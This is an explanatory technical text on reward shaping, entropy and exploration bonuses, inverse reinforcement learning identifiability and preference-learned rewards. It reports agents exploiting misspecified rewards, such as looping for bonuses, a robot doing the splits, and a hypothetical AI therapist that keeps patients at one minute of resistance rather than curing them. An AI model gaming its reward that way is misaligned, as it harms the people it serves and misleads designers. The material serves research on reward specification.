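Entropy measures how random an agent's choice of action is. Designers often encourage randomness so that the agent keeps exploring, and they can do so in two places. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls these the entropy cost and the entropy reward. An entropy cost applies only to the actor's updates. The critic still predicts task reward alone, though for a more random policy. An entropy reward goes into the critic's training targets, so the critic predicts future randomness along with future task reward.

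Yu and colleagues tested the difference on a chain of five nodes, where the agent gets −0.05 per step until it reaches the last node and the run ends. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that includes an entropy reward. At first the agent acts almost at random, which earns it about 0.14 per step, so each step inside the chain gives a total of about +0.09, and the agent gets nothing more once the run ends. With a fixed entropy weight, the agent hardly ever learned to reach the end, and the critic's value estimates kept climbing during training, although the task itself never gives a positive reward. Those high estimates were correct for the training reward, which included the entropy reward.

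SAC usually adjusts the entropy weight as it learns. With this adjustment, the agent did solve the chain, but its values first rose far above the task return and then fell to the correct level. Values read halfway through training would therefore suggest a different goal from values read at the end. Two variants avoided most of this rise, so their values stayed closer to the task return. One kept the entropy cost but dropped the entropy reward, and the other subtracted a running average from the entropy reward so that it averaged zero.

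Behaviour can also outlast the bonus that caused it. In a second test, a two-legged robot earned up to 300 for walking to a distant point and lost 100 if it fell. Shortly after 1 million training steps, one SAC robot began doing the splits, which kept it from falling and let it collect entropy rewards until the time limit. By about 1.2 million steps those rewards had decayed, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. If the critic's estimates had adjusted to the decay by then, they would include almost no entropy reward, and inspecting them would not reveal why the robot was doing the splits.

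### Survival rewards

The entropy reward caused the problem in the chain because the agent received it at every step before the end and got nothing afterwards. Yu and colleagues note that any bonus of this kind can have the same effect in tasks where runs end. When they changed the chain so that runs never ended, all their variants learned the best behaviour. If runs never end, a constant bonus raises every state's value equally.

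Designers often add a per-step reward to keep an agent alive, upright or healthy. In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the designer rewards the rider at each step for balancing, and the total outgrows the reward for arriving. The rider goes in circles because turning toward the goal risks a fall.

Suppose the corridor agent gets a survival reward of h for each step that ends inside the corridor. Staying forever is worth 10h and leaving from C is worth 1, so the agent leaves as long as h is below 0.1. With h = 0.05, the values in A, B and C are 0.905, 0.95 and 1, instead of the 0.81, 0.9 and 1 they have without the reward. With h = 0.1, all three are 1. Above that, the agent stays inside and every cell is worth 10h. In this corridor, a survival reward flattens the critic's ranking but can't reverse it without also changing what the agent does, whereas the bonus for entering C reversed the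 ranking before it changed the agent's behavior.

Survival rewards don't normally fade, so a trained critic's value estimate includes the rewards the agent expects for staying alive over many future steps, and it drops sharply when the agent is in danger. The estimate also drops in danger for an agent that gets reward only at the exit, because a dead agent never arrives. Treating the drop as evidence that an agent pursues survival for its own sake therefore confuses reward with value. The critic's output alone can't show whether the drop comes from losing survival rewards or from a lower chance of reaching the exit. The same ambiguity affects any agent with a health term in its reward, such as one trained on the survival game Crafter.

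### Progress proxies

A dense proxy for progress does not naturally fade, and it makes states valuable according to how much progress remains to be made from them. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a grid where the agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. The designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for every move toward the goal and 0 for any other move, with no discounting. The agent can then raise its return without limit by repeatedly stepping away from the goal and approaching it again. If it instead walked straight to the goal, its values would be highest in the corner furthest from the goal, much like the instalment agent's.

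Knox also considers the opposite scheme, with 0 for a move toward the goal and −1 for any other. The agent has no reason to loop, but it has learned to avoid moves the designer labelled as bad, and those labels are wrong if the goal changes location. The critic wouldn't help to find the old goal, because every cell's optimal value is 0, as it is when the optimal advantage serves as the reward.

### Bonuses as shaping over what the agent knows

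Exploration bonuses differ from ordinary shaping because they depend on what the agent has already seen. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) covers both using a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats learning itself as a decision problem. The agent begins with a prior probability for each environment it might be in. A BAMDP state combines the agent's physical state s with the history h of everything it has observed so far. A BAMDP policy is a whole learning algorithm, because it determines the next action from both s and h.

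The optimal value of such a state splits into two parts. With h₀ for the empty history:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

The bracket is the value of information, the extra return the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, or how good the physical state looks before the agent has learned anything. Ruling out an empty part of a maze has positive value of information because the agent can then search the rest. Watching random television has none, however surprising the pictures are, because they don't help the agent get more reward.

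Lidayan and colleagues sort bonuses by the component of value they signal. Novelty, prediction-error and entropy bonuses are proxies for the value of information, while rewards for getting near a goal or keeping hold of a ball are proxies for the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when it is a poor match for the true value. This distinction also explains why novelty bonuses make a critic's values so hard to interpret. The value of information depends on what the agent knew at the time, but a critic whose only input is the physical state can represent it only as a property of that state.

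A bonus is a potential difference in this larger problem if it has the form γφ(h′) − φ(h), where φ is the potential, h is the history so far and h′ is the history one step later. Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form, and no others, always preserve the best learning algorithm. This matters for meta-learning, in which an outer program trains the learner itself. In one experiment, the learner had ten pulls on two levers that paid off with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the designers wanted it to stick with a lever that had paid. The outer program found good learners sooner when the designers used the number of pulls on the first winning lever as a potential. But when they added that number directly to the reward, the program produced learners that kept pulling a bad lever after it had paid once by chance.

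Most designers care about the final policy, and using a potential over histories isn't enough to protect it. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus eventually becomes harmless if φ also has an upper limit and never decreases during training, as with the number of different states visited so far. Because φ can't rise forever, the amount it can still gain eventually falls below any given threshold, and from then on the bonus can't make a policy look better by more than that threshold. We can't tell from the theorem when this will happen, so a critic read earlier may still include a large contribution from the bonus.

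They compared such a bonus with an entropy bonus on a task with 100 levers, one of which paid 10. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent explored more than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right lever. With the entropy bonus, it kept switching between that lever and others. In Mountain Car, they rewarded distance from the valley floor, and the agent learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward. Using current distance as an ordinary potential was safe but didn't speed up learning, while a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far was safe and sped up learning.

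Prediction error can go up and down, so it doesn't meet the condition as it stands. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. One is over states and comes from the errors of a fixed prediction model. The other is over histories and comes from the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of examples. With these potentials, the agent no longer gains by sitting in front of the television.

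A harmless bonus of this sort still changes the critic's values. Once φ has stopped rising at some level K, the bonus is γK − K on every step. In a task that never ends, this lowers all values by K and preserves their order. When runs can end at different times, a nonzero final potential can again change which action is best. If staying in the corridor gives 0.05 per step and leaving gives nothing, the agent should stay. With K = 1, however, staying is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and leaving from C is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent leaves. The usual remedy is to set the potential to 0 at the end of each run, but Lidayan and colleagues object that what the agent learned in one run is still useful in the next. A designer can avoid this conflict by using a potential that starts below zero and rises to 0, since the bonus then vanishes when exploration is complete.

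### Shaped rewards in driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping and judged that 2 more arguably did. The extra terms encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. These behaviours often go with good driving, but not always. For example, a car may need to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

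Knox and colleagues examined 10 of the 19 papers in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. Eight of those 10 were among the shaped ones:

| Among the 8 shaped papers examined in detail | Papers |
|---|---|
| Separated the shaping from the true reward | 0 |
| Discussed whether the shaping was safe | 0 |
| Acknowledged that they used shaping | 2 |
| Discussed its undesirable effects | 1 |
| Reported the agent's return | 3 |

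The paper that discussed undesirable effects reported that its car always tried to stay in the centre of the track and so missed the best trajectories. When there is no separate true reward, nobody can work out what the critic's values would have been without the shaping. Outsiders often couldn't even reconstruct the training reward, because only 1 of the 10 papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run.

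Knox and colleagues also compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher total. Knox's lecture gives a simple example of how this happens, in which four steps of progress at +1 and a crash at −1 total 3, while the parked car gets 0. One of the published rewards it lists gives up to 1 per step for speed and −10 for a collision, so ten steps at full speed offset the penalty for a crash. If a critic trained on such a reward valued a drive that was going to end in a crash above a parked car, its ranking would be correct for the training reward.

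These counts come from a small sample of papers from 2021 or earlier, and deciding what qualifies as shaping takes judgement when a paper doesn't state its true objective. The sums leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A preference for crashing can also come from a collision penalty that is too small. Knox and colleagues explain that one reason to choose a small penalty is that a large one may teach a car that is still learning never to move. They suggest starting low and raising the penalty to its true level as the car improves.

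Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and they think trial and error may be the reason. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. In the corridor, a designer working this way would see the agent loop at b = 0.3, lower the bonus to 0.2, and stop tuning once the agent walked out. The critic's values would still peak at B, and one extra cell would be enough to make the agent loop again.

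## What behaviour and values can determine about the reward

When a driving team does not publish its reward function, outsiders can only infer it from the car's behaviour, or from the car's critic if they have access to it. How precisely they can infer the reward depends on how many other rewards would have produced the same evidence. Skalse and colleagues treat each source of evidence as a function that turns a reward into data, such as a Q-function, a policy or a list of preferences. Rewards that lead to identical data form a group, and the data can only identify the group, not which reward in it the team used.

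Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the inferred reward is for. If someone only wants to compute an optimal policy, and all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies, any of them will do. Someone who wants to know the agent's goals needs those rewards to have more in common than their optimal policies. Further processing can't reduce the ambiguity, because anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy is computed from the optimal Q-function, so it can't contain more information about the reward than the Q-function does.

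### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one of its rewards into another. Potential shaping is one such change. Another, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the door from C to G opens on one try in ten. A reward of 1 for getting through then averages 0.1 per try. So does a reward of −0.8 for getting through and 0.2 for finding the door stuck, since 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1. Q-values depend on the reward only through this average, so they are the same whether the agent is rewarded for leaving or for failing to leave. S′-redistribution also includes any change to the reward for moves that can't happen.

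The broadest kind of change is an optimality-preserving transformation. Take any function Ψ of the state as the new value function, and choose a new reward R₂ so that the optimal actions under the old reward R₁ achieve exactly Ψ and all other actions fall short:

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁

The shortfall can be any size. Potential shaping meets this condition, and so does the harmless bonus of 0.05 for staying in B.

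The table gives the results for environments with finitely many states and actions, assuming unlimited data. A maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) policy maximises the task reward plus an entropy reward, as SAC agents are trained to do. In a "noisy" comparison, a labeller usually prefers the run with the higher return but makes more mistakes when the returns are close.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
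|---|---|
| Q-function | S′-redistribution |
| Advantage function | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| MCE policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Set of all optimal policies | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Changes to impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states; changes to unreachable moves |
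| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least the changes in the row above, and multiplying the reward by a positive number |

Noisy comparisons contain more information than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. If a labeller can compare a single step with no step at all, the answers reveal the reward for that step. Suppose the labeller chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(return). The labeller would then prefer stepping into G to taking no step 73% of the time if the step has a reward of 1, and 27% of the time if shaping has changed that reward to −1. This works only if labellers judge a fragment by the rewards inside it and not by what they expect to follow. Comparisons of complete runs from the same start reveal nothing about Φ, because shaping lowers all their returns by the same amount.

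### Getting the training reward back from Q-values

Potential shaping is missing from the table's first row, so exact Q-values do reveal it. Rearranging the definition of Q gives the average reward for each action:

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

For an optimal agent, V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. For any other agent, it is the average of the Q-values under the agent's policy. Someone who has the exact Q-values and knows the policy, the environment's dynamics and the discount factor can therefore calculate the average training reward for every action, shaping included. For the corridor agent with Φ = 2V, the calculation gives:

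| Cell | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.162 | −0.162 | 0 |
| B | −0.342 | −0.18 | 0 |
| C | −0.38 | −0.2 | −1 |

Going right from C, which takes the agent to the goal G, has the largest penalty in the corridor, and no action has a positive reward. These are exactly the rewards the agent received in training, but anyone who looked for the goal by finding the highest reward would rule out G first. The agent goes to G because staying in the corridor would lead to a larger total penalty. Computing the optimal policy from this table gives the right behaviour, but recovering the intended reward of 1 from −1 requires knowing Φ.

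The calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. If someone assumes the unshaped agent's discount factor is 0.99 when it is 0.9, the reward for stepping from B into C comes out as 0.9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.09 instead of 0. Errors in the critic matter even more. An agent that earns 1 per step forever with γ = 0.99 has a value of 100, so if its Q-values are off by 1%, the calculated reward can be off by almost 2, when the true reward is 1.

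Many critics estimate only V. Subtracting γV(s′) from V(s) along the agent's path gives the rewards it collects, which are 0, 0 and −1 for the agent above. It doesn't give the penalties for staying, which make leaving worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues note that V is enough to determine the reward if the reward depends only on the current state and the policy is known.

### What behaviour hides

The four corridor agents with different potentials have the same advantages. If they were Boltzmann-rational, they would all have the same policy, and we couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour, however long we watched.

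Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward that fits a given policy when the agent also gets an entropy reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a recipe. Choose any function v of the state, and set

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

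where π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action and λ is the weight of the entropy reward. The observed policy is then optimal, and v is its value function. An IRL method therefore has one free number for every state, and it could produce any value function it liked.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a | s). The agent then gets a larger penalty for actions it takes less often. For an agent that goes right from C 66% of the time, stays 24% and goes left 10%, with λ = 0.1, these penalties are about 0.04, 0.14 and 0.23. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't single out G.

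The behaviour of an agent that never makes mistakes provides even less information about the reward. An optimal agent walks straight out whether or not it could get 0.05 for staying in B. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 would stay in B 26% of the time without that bonus and 36% with it, so the bonus can be inferred from how often it makes the mistake of staying. The reward in places that an optimal agent never visits is even harder to infer. If a side room opened off B, the reward inside could be almost anything, because a large enough penalty at its door would explain why the agent stays out.

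*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends these limits beyond small grids to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for agents with an entropy reward and runs of fixed length. In this setting, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to it in situations that the agent has zero probability of reaching.

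They also study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recorded runs, but only in the directions that the data can identify. Suppose an auditor describes the corridor reward with two features, one for entering G and one for the shaping term of a known potential. More runs would improve the estimate of the first feature's weight but would provide no information about the second's.

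### Equivalent rewards outside their home environment

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A reward inferred from Boltzmann-rational or MCE behaviour therefore ranks every policy correctly, and they call the remaining ambiguity about the reward "unproblematic". This supports the common reply that the ambiguity doesn't matter because rewards that fit the same behaviour lead to the same policy. The result assumes that the agent really acts in one of these two ways, and that the environment and discount factor stay the same.

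For optimal agents the guarantee is weaker. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies but, in all but the most trivial environments, may rank other policies wrongly. Even the optimal policies are certain only if the agent shows every action that ties for best. If it always takes the same one of two equally good routes, an IRL method can't determine whether the other route is just as good or worse. The ranking matters because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, an agent trained on the inferred reward may never reach an optimal policy.

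Changing the discount factor breaks the equivalence. If a new agent with γ = 0.7 is given the reward shaped with Φ = 2V for γ = 0.9, staying in C forever has a return of −0.2 / 0.3 = −0.67. Entering G gives −1, so the agent walks to C and stops. With the plain reward of 1 for entering G, the same agent enters G. A smaller change in γ is enough if the potential is larger. With Φ = 12V, entering G gives −11 and staying in C gives −1.2 per step. At γ = 0.9, staying forever has a return of −12, so the agent enters G. At γ = 0.89, the return from staying is −10.9, so the agent stays.

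Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in every environment where actions make a difference. However close the two discount factors are, the group contains rewards that differ by up to the maximum their measure allows.

They prove the same for any change in how the environment responds to actions, and the stuck door shows why. The reward of −0.8 for getting through and 0.2 for finding the door stuck was equivalent to the intended one while the door opened on one try in ten. If the door is repaired so that it always opens, an agent that optimises this reward will stay inside, because leaving now always gives −0.8. Data from the old corridor could not have ruled this reward out. A reward changed only by potential shaping would still be equivalent to the intended one after the repair, because Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for any dynamics, as long as the reward still depends on the state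 the agent actually reaches.

The reply also fails when the purpose is to name the agent's goal, even if nothing changes. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that Skalse and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no and is hard to carry out except in simple cases. They propose measuring the largest loss that any reward in the group could cause for a given use, and choosing the answer that minimizes that loss.

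If an auditor of the corridor agent knows only that Φ is some multiple of V between 0 and 2V, they can still predict the agent's route without error. But the reward for entering G could be anything from −1 to 1. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which could be off by as much as 1 in either direction and would suggest that the agent gets nothing for reaching its goal. In larger problems, an estimate chosen this way may not be one of the rewards that fit the data.

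### Evidence from several agents

When equivalent rewards lead to different behaviour, the difference can also help to identify the reward. For example, if two agents have the reward with Φ = 2V, the one with γ = 0.9 leaves the corridor and the one with γ = 0.7 stops in C. With the plain reward, both would leave, so observing both agents shows which of the two rewards they have.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for agents with an entropy reward, data from two discount factors or from sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains intuitively that the reward cannot be identified if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would produce the same shaped reward.

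Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test that a computer can run. When only the discount factor differs, the test writes each action's transition probabilities as a matrix, subtracts each of the other matrices from the first, and stacks the differences. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stack (its number of independent rows) is one less than the number of states. The corridor has four cells and its stack has rank 3, so its reward is identifiable up to a constant.

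However, the method requires all the agents to have the same reward. Correct shaping breaks this assumption because each agent's shaping term has to use that agent's discount factor. With such shaping, both corridor agents would walk out, and the method would return the plain reward for entering G. That is the intended objective, but neither agent received that reward in training.

Some parts of the reward can't be determined from behaviour, however many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, whose changes depend only on its own past. Suppose a lamp in a task that never ends switches on and off at random, and the agent gets a reward of 5 whenever the lamp is on. The agent can't affect the lamp, so it would behave the same way if the reward were 0 or −5, even though its critic's value estimates change sharply when the lamp switches.

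Auditors usually have only one trained agent. To train a second one with a different discount factor, they would need the reward code, which they could then read directly. Moving the trained agent to a second environment doesn't meet the theorems' assumptions either, because each agent must be optimal in its own environment. Combining different kinds of evidence may be more practical. Skalse and colleagues note that Q-values and the returns of complete runs leave different features of the reward undetermined. Q-values can't distinguish the two rewards for the stuck door, but recorded returns can, because getting through adds 1 to the return under one reward and subtracts 0.8 under the other.

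### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to narrow the choice is to restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), trains a network to distinguish an expert's behaviour from that of a second agent, while the second agent learns to imitate the expert. The network's score contains a reward term and a separate potential-based term, which is meant to absorb any shaping and leave the reward term free of it.

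The two terms separate only if the reward term depends on nothing but the current state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward has this form and the environment meets a condition called decomposability, the method can recover the true reward up to a constant. The recovered reward then also works under any other dynamics. They also prove that no other kind of reward can be this robust. For example, the corridor reward with Φ = V depends on both the cell and the button the agent presses, giving 0 for "right" and a penalty for anything else. If someone swapped the controls, an agent with this reward would keep pressing "right" and end up stuck in A.

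To see why the restriction removes shaping, suppose the corridor agent gets a reward of 1 for being in G and then starts again in A, so that the run never ends. Shaping adds γΦ(next cell) − Φ(current cell). For this term to depend only on the current cell, Φ must be the same in every cell the agent could reach next. From B it can reach A, B and C, and from C it can reach B, C and G, so Φ must be a single number k everywhere. Shaping then subtracts 0.1k from every reward, so G still has the highest reward.

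If the run ends after G, the leftover constant can again make the goal look like the worst place in the corridor, even though the reward depends only on the state. The potential must be 0 at the end, so with k = 2 the reward is −0.2 in A, B and C and −1 in G. The decomposability condition rules this case out. *f-IRL* (2020) describes the condition as a link between every pair of states and calls it mild, but the end of a run lacks such links because the agent can reach it only from G.

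*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that decomposability is not enough, because in some cases that satisfy it the method still leaves more than a constant undetermined. It replaces the condition with

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The condition means that a function of the state whose average never changes from one step to the next must be a constant. An environment with two halves that the agent can't cross between would fail, because a different constant could apply in each half.

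The restriction helps with potential-based shaping because the shaped training reward usually depends on the next state. The method therefore returns the unshaped reward, which an auditor looking for the intended objective wants. The restriction doesn't help in the same way with other terms. For example, a bonus for entering C from B depends on the move and can't be written as potential-based shaping, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a reward that includes it.

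### Wrong assumptions about the agent

All these results assume that the auditor knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong the auditor can be about this before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. A wrong β does little harm. If an agent has β = 10 and the auditor assumes 5, the auditor infers a penalty of 0.2 for staying in C when it should be 0.1, but all the penalties double, so the ranking of policies is still correct. For a method based on Boltzmann-rationality, any error other than a wrong β risks changing the ranking.

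A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. MCE agents don't always do this, because they may prefer a worse action that leads to states where they can act more randomly. Treating a SAC agent as Boltzmann-rational can therefore give a reward with the wrong optimal policy. Methods that assume perfect optimality tolerate no error in their assumption about how the agent behaves.

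People are particularly hard to model because they seem not to discount the way reinforcement-learning agents do. Studies of human behaviour suggest hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1 / (1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit of 30 comes one step later. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

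Such a person's behaviour depends on how they handle the change of mind. Someone who sticks to the plan joins and exercises. Someone who doesn't foresee the change joins but goes home, and someone who does foresee it never joins. All three have the same reward and discounting, so an auditor would have to know which type of person they were watching.

Even that would not be enough. Skalse and Abate show that, for agents of the last two types who also make Boltzmann-like mistakes, behaviour can't rule out a counterpart of potential shaping. They also prove that, in almost any environment where runs have a limited length, some reward that fits the behaviour equally well has different optimal policies for an agent with ordinary discounting, unless that agent discounts the first step by the same amount as the observed one. With the weights above, the person's first-step discount is 1/2, so a reward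 inferred from their behaviour can't reliably train an agent with γ = 0.9.

Auditors of trained agents face a simpler version of the same problem, because they may not know the agent's discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that no IRL method based on one of the standard models of behaviour is robust to an error in it. The corridor agent with Φ = 2V, for example, has a discount factor of 0.9. If an auditor assumes γ = 0.7, they will predict from the true training reward that the agent stops in C. The agent walks out, so the auditor rejects the correct reward.

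## Rewards learned from human preferences that absorb value

An auditor who assumes the wrong discount factor can reject an agent's true reward. Designers run a similar risk when they learn a reward from people's choices, because they have to assume how those choices depend on reward. Suppose people judge a piece of behaviour by what it is likely to lead to, but the designer assumes they judge only what happens during it. The learned reward will then include some of the value of what comes next. The agent trains on something that can closely resemble a shaped reward, even though nobody added a shaping term.

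### Fitting a reward to choices

The usual method shows people pairs of short stretches of behaviour and asks which they prefer. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used clips of 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds of play, and up to 6,800 comparisons per run. A neural network called the reward model assigns a number r̂ to each step. The method adds up these numbers over each clip and assumes that

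P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(total r̂ of second − total r̂ of first))

Training adjusts r̂ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The agent then learns with r̂ as its reward.

A clip's partial return is the total reward within it, excluding any reward that comes afterwards. For example, suppose two one-step clips from the corridor both start in B, and the agent steps right into C in one and stays put in the other. Both earn 0 under the intended objective, so a labeller who judged by partial return would choose at random. A labeller who knows where the exit is will usually pick the step into C, and to fit that choice the reward model has to assign the step more reward than staying put.

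Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which description fits real people better. They taught 50 people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and small costs for driving, and collected 1,812 preferences. They compared partial return with regret, which measures how far a clip's actions fall short of the best ones:

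regret = sum over the clip of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Here V* and Q* are the values under an optimal policy, so regret is the clip's total optimal advantage with the sign reversed. On a measure of prediction error, guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. People also favoured clips that ended in a better position than they started in, even among pairs with the same difference in partial return. Regret is still far from a perfect predictor, but the partial-return assumption leaves out something people clearly care about.

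### When the fitted reward is value

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus the value of the state where it ends:

bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} + V(s_T)

V is the labeller's own estimate of what will follow, and it may be wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out what happens when people choose in this way but the designer fits partial return. They prove that the fitted reward equals V plus a constant, under these conditions:

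- the data are unlimited, and choices follow the logistic formula with bootstrapped return in place of partial return;
- the reward model depends only on the state;
- each comparison is between two single steps from the same state;
- the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states.

In the corridor, such a labeller would value arriving in A, B, C and G at 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The fitted reward for arriving in each cell is then that value plus a constant. If the constant is 0, an agent that stays in C collects 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 9, while leaving is worth 1, so it never leaves. If the constant is −1, the agent gets −0.1 for each step it stays in C and 0 for entering G, so it goes to G.

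The comparisons can't determine this constant, because it adds the same amount to both clips. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in grid worlds where runs can end. Rewards fitted with partial return led to catastrophically bad behaviour until the researchers added a stopgap. Marklund and colleagues study a task that never ends, where a constant makes no difference, so a badly chosen constant can't cause the trouble they find.

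### How little value it takes

Their definition also covers rewards that have absorbed only some value. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some c above 0, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1,

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

The degree of conflation β is the weight on value, so at β = 1 the agent is trained on value alone. It is unrelated to the earlier β, which measured how rarely a Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes. V* here is a relative value, meaning the expected total of future rewards after subtracting the best achievable average reward from each one. The subtraction keeps the total finite without discounting.

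The example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. An agent that tries to move on from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on, while the worst goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning an average reward of −1.

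Suppose only the instrumental goal's reward changes, from −1 to M/20. An agent that stays there then gets M/20 on every step. The terminal goal's reward is 20 times larger, but each visit comes with a long wait in the common state, so an agent that keeps moving on averages much less. The conditions that Marklund and colleagues derive imply that the agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever ε is below 1/19, however large M is.

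The same thing happens when the conflation is small. The table uses M = 100 and ε = 0.01, and shifts the values so that the common state's value is 0.

| State | True reward | Relative value | Learned reward with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The instrumental goal is one step from the large reward, so its value is nearly as high as the terminal goal's. Giving value a weight (β) of 3% raises the instrumental goal's learned reward to 1.9, although its true reward is −1. An agent that stays there averages those amounts per step, while an agent that keeps moving on averages about 1 in learned reward and 0.97 in true reward. With these numbers, staying yields more learned reward than moving on once β exceeds about 0.02.

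The general theorem applies to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If the learned reward has at least that degree for every M and ε, any policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses stricter conditions than necessary, with ε below a third of the minimum degree and M above 9 divided by the square of that degree. A separate theorem covers a reward fitted to single-step comparisons, where β is 1. The agent then gets stuck for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

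Both theorems apply only to this three-state task, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some high-value states are easy to revisit but have below-average reward. They imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive behaviour. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a useful step that the therapist can repeat indefinitely, whereas a cured patient stops coming. A therapist rewarded for that step could keep patients at one minute instead of curing them. Marklund and colleagues concede that a real learned reward is unlikely to be the exact mixture of r and V* that their definition requires. They expect longer clips to produce some blend of reward and value, but they prove the learning result only for single steps.

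An interpreter who found high reward at the instrumental goal would correctly identify what the agent pursues. But the labellers valued that state only for what came after it, so the designer would be wrong to conclude that they wanted it for its own sake.

### When the fitted reward is the advantage

Learned value can also do much less harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what the same method learns if people choose by regret. Negative regret is a sum of optimal advantages, and the method fits a function whose sum over each clip explains the choices, so it learns the optimal advantage A*, up to a constant.

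This function is a shaped reward with the potential Φ = V*. Averaging the shaped reward over the possible next states gives

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

In the corridor, the shaped reward equals the advantage at each step, but when moves can fail, the two are equal only on average. If the door from C to G opens on one try in ten, V*(C) is about 0.53. The shaped reward is then 0.47 when the door opens and −0.053 when it sticks, which averages 0 over many tries. The advantage of trying is 0 whether or not the door opens, because trying is the optimal action.

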